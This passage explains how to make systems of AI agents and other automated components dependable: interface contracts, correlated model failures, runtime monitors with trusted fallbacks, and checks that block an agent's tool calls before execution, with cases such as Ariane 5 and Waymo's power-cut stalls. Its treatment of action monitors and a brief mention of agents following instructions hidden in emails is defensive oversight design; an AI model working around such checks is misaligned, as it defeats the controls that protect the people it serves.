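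Contracts for AI agents also need to allow more variation than a contract for a square-root function, because an agent can handle the same claim well in several ways. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore has each contract define a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to answer or passing the case to a person. It keeps limits that change more often than behaviour in a separate document that several contracts can share, so the insurer could raise its $10,000 ceiling without rewriting every agent's contract. *Agent Contracts* (2026) also puts budgets for time and other resources into the contract.

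### Composing two contracts

Suppose the triage agent assumes that every claim arrives with a valid policy number, and guarantees a complete handoff. The assessment agent assumes a complete handoff, and guarantees that it will never request a payment larger than the amount claimed. Engineers can combine the two contracts, both in saturated form, into one contract for the pair:

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

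*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ (everything outside *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

The joint guarantee requires both agents to keep their own guarantees. The joint assumption cannot be only *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, because the insurer's customers would then have to make sure that the triage agent completed its handoffs. The assessment agent assumes that these handoffs are completed, but the triage agent already guarantees it. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) explains that the rule has to allow for one component supplying what another assumes. The added term does this by removing the requirement that the outside world prevent behaviours the components themselves rule out.

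Applied to the two agents, the rule sorts every possible run:

| Policy number | Handoff | Payment request | Meets joint assumption | Meets joint guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Complete | Within amount claimed | Yes | Yes |
| Valid | Complete | Too large | Yes | No |
| Valid | Incomplete | Any size | Yes | No |
| Missing | Complete | Within amount claimed | No | Yes |
| Missing | Complete | Too large | Yes | No |
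| Missing | Incomplete | Any size | No | Yes |

A claim with a valid policy number always meets the joint assumption, and only the run in the top row then meets the joint guarantee. So if both agents keep their contracts, the customer gets a complete handoff and a payment request no larger than the claim.

The bottom row shows a gap in the insurer's protection. A missing policy number releases the triage agent from its guarantee. The incomplete handoff that may follow releases the assessment agent too, so it can request a payment of any size without breaking its contract. The insurer can close the gap by refining the triage contract so that it assumes nothing about incoming claims and requires the agent to send any claim without a policy number back to the customer. Until then, the payment service still limits the damage because it refuses any payment above $10,000, regardless of what either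 agent assumes.

Combining contracts cannot produce a guarantee that the separate contracts do not support. In the hailstorm, the insurer's 50 payment agents overloaded a service that can take 100 requests per second. If the agents' contracts do not cover request rates, the combined contract does not either. If each agent guarantees at most two requests per second, the combined contract limits the total to 100.

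Contracts can also let components share a duty, so that no single component has to perform it every time. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) describes two transport vehicles and a camera vehicle serving a construction site. When a call comes in, the camera vehicle and at least one transport vehicle must respond. This shared duty counts for half of an overall score, and each vehicle's own requirements count for a sixth. A transport vehicle that travels in bad weather gets only half credit for its own requirements.

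If a single call comes during a storm, the overall score is 11/12 if one transporter goes, 10/12 if both go, and at most 1/2 if neither goes. Sending one is best, but each transporter needs to know whether the other is going. Dewes and Dimitrova's contracts settle this by specifying how well each vehicle must meet its own requirements, but not how it must do so. Separate teams can then design the vehicles.

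### Guarantees that hold only some of the time

Agents that run on language models cannot be expected to keep a guarantee every time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) builds on Varun Bhardwaj's framework from earlier that year, which separates hard constraints from soft ones. A single violation of a hard constraint breaks the contract, but an agent may deviate from a soft constraint if it recovers within a set number of steps. The insurer might make "never request more than the amount claimed" hard and "reply in the customer's language" soft. The agent satisfies the contract if it meets each kind of requirement with at least a stated probability.

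The earlier work tested seven models over 1,980 sessions. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%, and checking took less than 10 milliseconds per action.

For one agent to hand work to another, the framework sets four conditions:

- The output of the sending agent has the type that the receiving agent expects.
- That output, together with any rule about the handoff itself, meets the receiving agent's preconditions.
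- The sending agent's policies allow nothing that the receiving agent's policies prohibit.
- If the sending agent has had to recover from a deviation, the result still meets the receiving agent's preconditions.

These conditions are enough when guarantees always hold. When they hold only with some probability, the framework's first version also assumed that, given a proper handoff, the second agent's success does not depend on the first agent's. Engineers could then multiply the components' success rates to find how often all of them would succeed. Five components that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed in about 59% of runs (0.9⁵).

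The same five components each fail in 10% of runs. If their failures are not independent, all five could succeed in anywhere from 50% of runs, if no two ever fail in the same run, to 90%, if they always fail together.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the assumption on 18,000 simulated retail and financial tasks, each handed from one agent to another. Ordinary code, not a language model, scored the results. In a third of the tasks, both agents ran the same small model, Mistral Small 24B. The first agent failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. Both failed on 2,177 (90%) of the 2,418 tasks where at least one failed.

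Some of that overlap could arise because bad output from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. However, in a side experiment where two agents ran the same model and never saw each other's output, both failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks that either failed. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the association. Whether that model came from the same company made no consistent difference.

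The 90% figure comes from models that fail about four tasks in ten, so it should not be applied to stronger ones. When Grok 4.5 took the first position, it failed only 33 of 1,901 tasks. The second agent failed all 33 and 80 others, so both agents failed 29% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Their failures were still strongly associated, but only the second agent failed most of these tasks.

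Shared failures can help or harm, depending on how the agents are arranged. In a chain where every agent must succeed, they help. The two Mistral agents succeeded together on 59.7% of tasks, while multiplying their success rates gives only 38.1%. But if the insurer adds a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes, shared failures do harm because the second agent tends to fail on the same tasks. An engineer who assumed independence would expect 14.6% of tasks to get past both agents, but the true figure could be more than twice that. The insurer should therefore run the reviewer on a different model from the agent it reviews.

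### A lower bound without independence

An engineer can narrow the range of 50% to 90% by measuring how often each pair of agents both succeed. Suppose three agents each succeed in 60 tasks out of 100, and any two of them both succeed in 46.5. Of the 60 tasks on which the first agent succeeds, the second agent also succeeds in 46.5, and so does the third. Those two groups must overlap in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33 tasks. All three agents therefore succeed together at least 33% of the time, however their failures are related, whereas the individual success rates alone would only give a minimum of 0%.

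Bhardwaj and colleagues extend this reasoning with a linear program, a standard method for finding the lowest or highest value a quantity can take under given constraints. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 patterns. The program assigns a probability to each pattern so that all four agents succeed together as rarely as the measured rates permit, allowing for sampling error. The resulting probability is a lower bound on how often the whole group succeeds.

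Four agents running the same model attempted 717 tasks, and all four succeeded on 53.3% of them. Using the success rates of single agents and pairs, the program certified a floor of 24.6% for this joint success rate. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the floor to 41.2%. Most of the remaining gap to 53.3% comes from the allowance for sampling error.

If the insurer has already run its whole pipeline, it can count the successes directly. A success rate of 53.3% on 717 tasks supports a floor of about 50%, which is higher than the program's 41.2%. The program is useful when smaller groups of agents have worked together but the full pipeline has not yet run.

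Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence can go badly wrong, although it looks easier. For the three agents above, a common model puts the chance of complete success at 39.2%, but the same measurements are compatible with 33%. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a case in which 33% was the truth. A lower bound that should have been right 95% of the time was right in 36% of trials with 250 tasks and in 1% of trials with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong number.

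The number of patterns in the linear program doubles with each added agent, so a pipeline of fifty stages is too large to solve. A certified floor applies only to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement that the engineers tested. If the insurer upgrades the model behind one agent, it has to measure again.

### Ariane 5: an assumption missing from the specification

All of these methods depend on someone writing down the assumptions. On June 4, 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, which engineers had carried over from Ariane 4 with almost the same software.

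One calculation in Ariane 5's inertial reference unit converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never came near that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number overflowed during a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off, and the unit shut down. A backup unit running identical software had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

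In contract terms, the unit's precondition was that the number would fit into 16 bits. The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin made overflow impossible. That reasoning was hard to find in the documentation, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The board concluded that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its operating limits. It also recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive.

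Jézéquel and Meyer presented the accident as a lesson in design by contract. Ken Garlington, who argued with them at length online, took them to mean that contracts would have corrected the fault. Jézéquel replied that their claim was much more modest.

The board's findings suggest that a written precondition would have helped reviewers only if they also had the new trajectory to compare it with. Checking the precondition during the flight would not have been enough, because the software did detect the overflow and then shut down, as its specification required for any such error. Shutting down works for a random hardware fault, because a backup can take over, but not for a design error that both units share.

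### Mars Climate Orbiter: a written assumption that nobody checked

In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft even though the required units were in writing. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes a ground program that calculated the push from the orbiter's thrusters. The interface specification required newton-seconds, but the program reported pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software, which was designed for metric units, underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor.

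The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, and small errors built up over the nine-month journey. The navigators had planned for the orbiter to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at its closest point. Later estimates put the actual altitude at 57 kilometres, and the orbiter could not survive below 80.

The navigators relied on the specification, which the programmers had not followed. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the program from end to end against the specification. The team also had chances to catch the error during the flight. Formatting faults kept the navigators from using the program's files for the first four months. Within about a week of starting to use them in April 1999, the team could see that something was wrong with the data. They tried to resolve it by email instead of using the project's formal procedure for reporting problems.

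A check on the form of the data would not have helped, because a number in the wrong unit can still have a valid format, but a second source might have. The orbiter computed its own velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth. The board thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake, but the navigators did not know the figures existed until long after launch. The insurer could similarly compare the amount claimed with the total of the attached invoices, which would catch both the misplaced decimal point and the confusion of cents with dollars.

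### How strict an interface should be

When a message does not quite fit the contract, the receiving component can reject it or try to interpret it. Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's early technical standards, favoured tolerance. His advice, known as the robustness principle, is usually quoted as "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". It helped programs by different authors work together even when those authors had interpreted a specification slightly differently.

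In *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (RFC 9413), Thomson and Schinazi (2023) reassess that advice for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design. They accept that some readings of it have kept the internet healthy but warn that others make programs less able to work together over time. They recommend active maintenance instead of permanent tolerance, with engineers continuing to revise both the specification and the programs to reduce ambiguity.

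Accepting ambiguous input can cause harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a repair company's agent sends the insurer an incident date as 03/04/2026, and the assessment agent correctly guesses that this means April 3. Nobody tells the repair company to change its format. A second company copies the format but means March 4. By the time a wrong decision exposes the problem, dozens of companies may depend on the guess, and a strict rule on date formats would disrupt them all.

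Refinement allows a component to weaken its assumptions by accepting more kinds of message, as long as it still keeps its guarantees for every message it newly accepts. An assessment agent can safely accept both "2026-04-03" and "April 3, 2026", because each has only one meaning. If it also accepts "03/04/2026" and guesses whether that means March 4 or April 3, it breaks this rule because it can't guarantee a correct result.

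This matters more for AI agents than for older software. A conventional program often stops when it receives input in a format it does not recognise, but a language model can produce a plausible reading of almost anything, as the booking agent did with the contractor's trip. Unless the interface rejects incomplete messages before they reach the model, the insurer's system will by default treat them with Postel's tolerance.

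A single mismatched field can do great damage, as in CrowdStrike's faulty software update of July 2024, but strict interfaces also cause delays. If 2% of the 3,000 hailstorm claims arrive with an ambiguous date, a strict interface sends 60 back, and those customers wait longer for their money. With a tolerant interface, the insurer pays all 60 at once but gets some wrong. Rejection makes sense where a wrong guess could change who gets paid or how much. If only a middle initial is missing, it is better to accept the claim and correct the form later.

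The consequences of rejecting a message also depend on who can fix the component that sent it. When the insurer's own triage agent produces a bad date, an engineer can fix the problem the same day and no customer needs to know. When a repair company's agent produces the bad date, the insurer can only return the message and wait, unless the two companies have agreed beforehand who must correct such errors and how soon.

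## Runtime monitors with a trusted fallback

A contract states what a component must guarantee, but it cannot make the component comply. This matters most when nobody can fully check the component's code, as with a neural network that steers an aircraft. Engineers can then use runtime assurance, which adds a monitor and a fallback. The monitor is a simple program that detects when the component is about to cross a limit, and the fallback is a simpler, trusted behaviour that then takes over.

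Testing alone rarely gives enough confidence to do without a runtime monitor. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only if its odds are about one in a billion per flight hour. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

### The Simplex architecture

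The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper on upgrading control software safely. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it. A fallback controller does the job less well, but engineers have proved that it keeps the system within its limits. A monitor and a switch decide which of them is in charge, in a cycle that repeats many times a minute or a second:

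1. Sensors report the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
2. The advanced controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts where the system could be by the next check if the command goes ahead.
4. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from there, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise, it puts the fallback in control.

Engineers need proofs only for the fallback, the monitor and the switch. Hobbs and colleagues point out that these proofs do not get harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat them when they change that controller. A drone maker could install a new neural network every month and keep the same safety argument. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the advanced controller.

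A Simplex fallback runs different, much simpler software than the advanced controller, so the two are less likely to share a design error than a unit and its spare copy, as on Ariane 5.

Some designs use a filter that changes an unsafe command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching controllers. If a car's advanced controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² and anything above 0.5 m/s² would be unsafe, the filter passes on 0.5 m/s².

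### Switching while the fallback can still recover

A monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover, because it is too late once the system reaches its limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it has broken no rule, but no brakes can stop it in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore call a state safe only if the controller can keep the system within its limits from then on.

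Suppose a car must not hit a stopped lorry. It travels at speed *v* and can brake at rate *a*, and a delay *t* passes between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes take hold. The monitor has to act when the lorry is still at least this far away:

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

With a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s², the distances are:

| Speed | Travelled during the delay | Travelled while braking | Monitor must act at |
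|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 40 m/s | 20 m | 160 m | 180 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed. If an engineer tests the car at 20 m/s and fixes the trigger at 50 metres, the monitor will fail at 40 m/s, when the car needs 3.6 times the total distance to stop. The car will cover 20 metres before the brakes take hold and hit the lorry at about 36 m/s.

The trigger distance also has to allow for the time between checks. A monitor that checks ten times a second can react up to a tenth of a second late, and in that time a car at 40 m/s covers another four metres. The trigger then has to sit at 184 metres, or further out if the advanced controller might accelerate between checks. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues used a theorem prover at NASA to verify switching rules for drones. One rule makes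 a drone brake when it gets too close to the drone it is following. While proving this rule, they discovered that the proof required an upper limit on the time between checks.

The monitor needs a separate rule for returning control to the advanced controller. If it does so as soon as the gap exceeds 50 metres, the advanced controller may speed up and trigger the monitor again, making the car lurch as control switches back and forth. Engineers call this chattering and can prevent it by returning control only at a larger distance, say 80 metres.

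### The parts that ASTM F3269-21 requires

Aviation has turned this design into a published standard. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, presents runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a function safe at design time. ASTM, an international standards organisation, wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind. The standard calls the unverified component the complex function and places four trusted parts around it:

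- An input manager validates sensor readings and other data before the trusted parts rely on them.
- A safety monitor continuously evaluates the aircraft, the complex function or both, and selects a fallback when it detects misbehaviour.
- A switch carries out the monitor's selection.
- One or more recovery functions, the standard's name for fallbacks, keep the aircraft in a safe state.

The input manager is there because bad data can cause errors in a monitor as easily as in the component it checks. A monitor on the Mars Polar Lander that read the same leg signals as the landing software would also have registered a false touchdown.

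Nagarajan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the standard, explained the reasoning behind it while the committee was still voting on the text. The trusted parts must meet the level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own. The designer must also show that, in every condition in which the complex function will operate, some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some fallback can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid operation in that condition. For example, a drone whose only fallback is to land could not fly across a lake too wide for it to reach the shore.

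Two monitors can recommend conflicting actions, such as climbing to avoid an obstacle and landing because the battery is low. The standard requires a single, unambiguous selection and a clear order of priority, but leaves the order to the designer. Nagarajan and colleagues list choosing this order as a problem that needs more research.

A person can also serve as the fallback. One of the standard's appendices describes an autopilot that learns in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a recovery function takes over. If the recovery function also fails, the pilot can disengage the autopilot.

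### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot fainted over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this example, the pilot corresponds to the advanced controller.

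*Point of Recovery*, a US Air Force article by Shapiro, explains how the system works. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash looks likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does not respond, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control. In development tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure.

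The system's record in service is smaller but harder to dispute. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither page is dated, so the counts may have been made at different times. AFRL reports elsewhere that collisions with the ground cause roughly half of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. It says the system can prevent 98% of those deaths, but that figure describes expected performance rather than recorded saves.

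Counting an incident as a save means judging what would have happened without the system. That is easy when an unconscious pilot is seconds from the ground, but a little harder in two later incidents over Nevada, in which the pilots woke during the automatic climb and helped with the recovery. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that it credits the system with saving both pilots.

When a fallback rarely operates, evidence about its reliability builds up slowly. Garmin's Autoland, which can land a private aircraft in an emergency, is installed on more than 2,500 aircraft. It has had one recorded real-world activation, which succeeded (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

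### The cost of false alarms

A monitor can make a system unusable by intervening too often. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that pulled the aircraft up every time they did would ruin their missions. Shapiro therefore lists the requirements for Auto GCAS in this order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions ranks last even though it is the system's purpose. The system waits until the last moment when recovery is still possible, because triggering any earlier would interrupt more pilots who were about to pull up themselves.

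The US Navy tested separately for false alarms when it fitted a related system to older F/A-18 Hornets, according to NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025). The Defense Post reports that the Navy made sixteen flights over desert and mountains solely to confirm that the system would not issue needless warnings or recoveries. Aviation Week (2026) reports that the Navy will also begin fitting Auto GCAS itself to the newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

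Cautious assumptions also produce false alarms. Suppose the car in the braking example can brake at only 2.5 m/s² on a wet road, so that at 20 m/s it needs 90 metres to stop instead of 50. If the monitor always assumes a wet road, then on dry days it will brake hard for obstacles 50 to 90 metres away that the advanced controller had time to avoid, and each needless stop risks a collision from behind. An engineer can remove most of the extra distance on dry days by measuring the road's grip, but the monitor then depends on one more sensor.

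### Checking the fallback while the system runs

Classic Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have proved safe from every state in which it might take over. Engineers may be unable to produce such a proof for a group of aircraft whose paths cross. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the proof with a check at run time, so that even a faulty fallback cannot make the system unsafe.

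At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command. The fallback computes a plan that starts with that command and then steers the system to safety. The monitor simulates the plan and accepts it only if the system stays within its limits throughout and ends in a state that can remain safe indefinitely, such as parked at the roadside. The system then carries out the plan's first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

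The system therefore always holds a plan that has passed the check. It starts with one, and at every step it either continues its current plan or replaces it with another that has passed. This argument depends on a safe initial plan and an accurate model of how the system moves. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would be useless, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control as long as three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves a way to recover, the fallback always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor always accepts that plan.

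They tested the method on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards its centre. The fallback consisted of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system that engineers had studied mainly with two aircraft. The monitor enforced a separation of 1,500 feet:

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, with checked plans |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
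| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both methods were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary, and the checked plans interfered less. In another simulation, twelve robots crossed a circle. The monitor rejected ten plans, and every robot still arrived while keeping the minimum distance from the others.

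These results hold for simulated vehicles whose movements the monitor could predict well. Wind, worn parts or a faulty sensor would make its predictions less reliable. The monitor can allow for such uncertainty by checking every state the system might reach, rather than a single path. For seven robots, this check took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

### When every component falls back at once

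In these simulations, one monitor watched the whole group and switched every member together. Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, found that this approach fails as the group grows. When two robots were about to collide, the whole group turned back towards the edge of the circle. The robots then tried again, met another conflict and turned back again. There were no collisions, but in groups of 13 or more, no robot arrived.

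The researchers then let the monitor switch only some of the robots. It starts with the new plan for everyone, returns one robot to its stored plan and repeats the check, adding robots until the combination is safe. In the worst case, every robot returns to its stored plan, which has already passed. The table gives the average share of robots that reached their destination or came very close to it:

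| Robots | All switch together | Only some switch |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

Both methods rely on a central monitor that can see and command every robot. When separate teams build the components, each component usually has its own monitor. Phan, Yang and colleagues show in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* why independent monitors are not enough and how to connect them.

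Phan and colleagues give the example of a simulated rover with a limited battery and no map. A planning component chooses the next destination, and a navigation component steers towards it. When the battery runs low, the planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last charging station it passed. This is safe only if the return trip uses no more energy than the outward one. The navigator's advanced controller doesn't guarantee that, but its fallback does, because it retraces the recorded route. They therefore connect the two monitors so that when the planner switches to its fallback, the navigator must switch too.

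The planner's interface contract records what it needs from the navigator, and engineers can calculate the battery threshold from that without studying how the navigator works. The rover must turn back while it has enough charge for four things:

- one more planning period of travel at full power
- a half-turn
- the trip back over that last stretch
- the rest of the way to the station

In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of charge out of 100 and arrived with 0.07. The threshold let the rover use nearly all its charge, but a return trip that used 1% more energy would have stranded it. The formula includes an allowance for such errors, which Phan and colleagues set to zero because the simulated rover made none.

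Contracts also let engineers avoid examining every combination of controllers one by one. Ten components that can each run either of two controllers have 1,024 combinations. Phan and colleagues also require that the whole system stay safe when all the fallbacks are running together, because every component may have to switch at once.

Fallbacks that are each safe on their own can fail this condition by clashing, as when two cars pull over onto the same stretch of hard shoulder. They can also overload a shared resource. Suppose the insurer's monitor sends doubtful claims to five employees, who can each review ten an hour. On a normal day, it flags 2 claims out of 100. After a hailstorm, 3,000 claims arrive, and the monitor flags half of them because the damage looks unfamiliar. The five employees would need 30 hours to review those 1,500 claims. The storm raised both the number of claims and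 the share flagged for review, so an estimate of the workload based on normal days would be far too low.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis overloaded a shared fallback in this way on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark. When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it asks a remote team, whose staff give advice but do not take control of the car (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Stopping to ask is a reasonable fallback for a single car at a confusing junction.

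In its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests spiked, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it was running fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

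Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which reported on a city hearing in March 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that more than 1,500 taxis stalled, but a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice that just over 800 had entered the area. The SFCTA's figure therefore seems to count stops, with some taxis stopping more than once. Waymo employed about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

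Someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative described these obstructions to the state regulator as a "small number of instances".

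The next layer of protection was overloaded too. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the roads. Waymo suspended the service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves to avoid causing another jam.

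This could happen without any individual car malfunctioning. The cars shared a limited number of assistants and limited road space, and a single event made many of them need both at once. Each stationary car also made the traffic worse for the others. Waymo could have checked in advance whether its assistants could handle simultaneous requests from cars across a whole city, much as Phan and colleagues check that all fallbacks work together.

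Waymo's main remedy is a message it can now send to the whole fleet during a widespread power cut, so that cars need not contact remote staff at dark traffic lights, as its director of product management explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes the human check at those lights. Waymo's account does not include how often that check had caught a mistake, so it is hard to judge how much safety the company gave up. The message also helps only with the kind of event that Waymo now expects. An earthquake could cause a different problem that makes all the cars contact the same 70 people again.

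### When there is no safe state

Simplex works best when the system can stop, as a car can by parking. An aircraft in flight cannot do this. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site, and that a group of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. The aircraft can circle only until they run out of fuel.

Stopping can also protect one component but put others at risk. Fortune (2025) reported that during the San Francisco power cut, some Waymo cars halted in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

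Designers sometimes have to choose the least harmful outcome. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an uncrewed cargo aircraft from the German Aerospace Center whose monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. The operator may lose the aircraft, but it does not reach a populated area. If even this outcome is unacceptable, the standard's coverage rule forbids the operation.

A monitor in a car can measure the gap to a lorry as it closes, but software agents often act without such gradual warning. Once the insurer's payment service has sent money, no fallback can reliably recover it, so a monitor has to check the request before the service carries it out. The usual fallback is to hold the payment, which protects the insurer's money but leaves a customer with a valid claim waiting for a new roof.

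## Checks on AI agents' actions before they execute

An AI agent handling a claim can move money only by calling a tool. A tool call is a structured request, such as "pay", with fields for the claim number, the account and the amount. The harness receives the request from the model and passes it to the payment service. An action check is a test that runs between those two steps and either allows the call or blocks it.

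Tool calls are a natural place for a limit because they are much easier to inspect than reasoning. A tool call has a fixed form that an ordinary program can read, whereas a model can express one plan in many ways and may abandon it before acting. Xiao and colleagues point out that an agent's reasoning affects the outside world only through such calls. A ceiling on payments therefore works the same way whether the agent has misread an invoice or followed instructions hidden in an email. The insurer still has to make sure that every way of moving its money goes through the check.

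### Tests and temporal rules

ContrAgent (Xiao et al., September 2026) builds limits from predicates, which are small yes-or-no tests that don't use a language model. Some check the form of a call, such as which tool the agent is calling or whether a field matches a pattern. Others compare a number, such as the amount in a field or the number of calls so far, with a bound.

To express rules about order, ContrAgent combines these tests using linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. Its operators include "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". Let *a* mean that an approval arrives and *p* that the agent proposes a payment. The rule "approval before payment" is then:

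(not *p* until *a*) or (always not *p*)

The second half covers sessions in which the agent never proposes a payment, which also comply with the rule.

ContrAgent compiles each rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. The automaton reads one action at a time, and the test results determine its next state. The current state holds all the information the rule requires about the order of past events, while separate counters keep running totals. The checker therefore doesn't reread the session, and the time needed to check an action doesn't grow as the session gets longer.

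ContrAgent blocks a call only if it would break a rule permanently. No single action can break the rule "send a confirmation after each payment", because the agent might still send the confirmation later. ContrAgent keeps that rule pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a failure if the agent never sends the confirmation. Each rule can include an assumption about the agent's surroundings, as in an interface contract.

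### Four actions on one claim

Suppose each session of the insurer's payment agent handles one claim. The agent may not pay before the assessment agent approves the claim, pay more than $10,000 or pay twice. One automaton with four states can enforce all of this:

- **Waiting:** The claim has no approval. An approval leads to "approved", and any payment leads to "violation".
- **Approved:** A payment of up to $10,000 leads to "paid", and a larger one leads to "violation".
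- **Paid:** Any further payment leads to "violation".
- **Violation:** No action leads out of this state, so the checker blocks every call that would lead into it.

The payment agent now attempts four actions:

| Proposed action | State before | Verdict | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $6,000 | Waiting | Block | Waiting |
| Request approval, which the assessment agent grants | Waiting | Pass | Approved |
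| Pay $6,000 | Approved | Pass | Paid |
| Pay $6,000 again | Paid | Block | Paid |

The three payment requests are identical and each is below the ceiling, but the automaton allows only one because its decision also depends on earlier actions. A check based on the current call alone would have to allow all three or none. Tracking earlier actions closes a gap in the insurer's original limit, which let through two $6,000 payments on the same claim.

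A blocked call leaves the state unchanged. ContrAgent sends the agent the rule it would have broken and, where possible, the step to take first. After the first block, ContrAgent would notify the payment agent that it needs an approval. The insurer could also configure ContrAgent to substitute a safe action or to pass the case to an employee.

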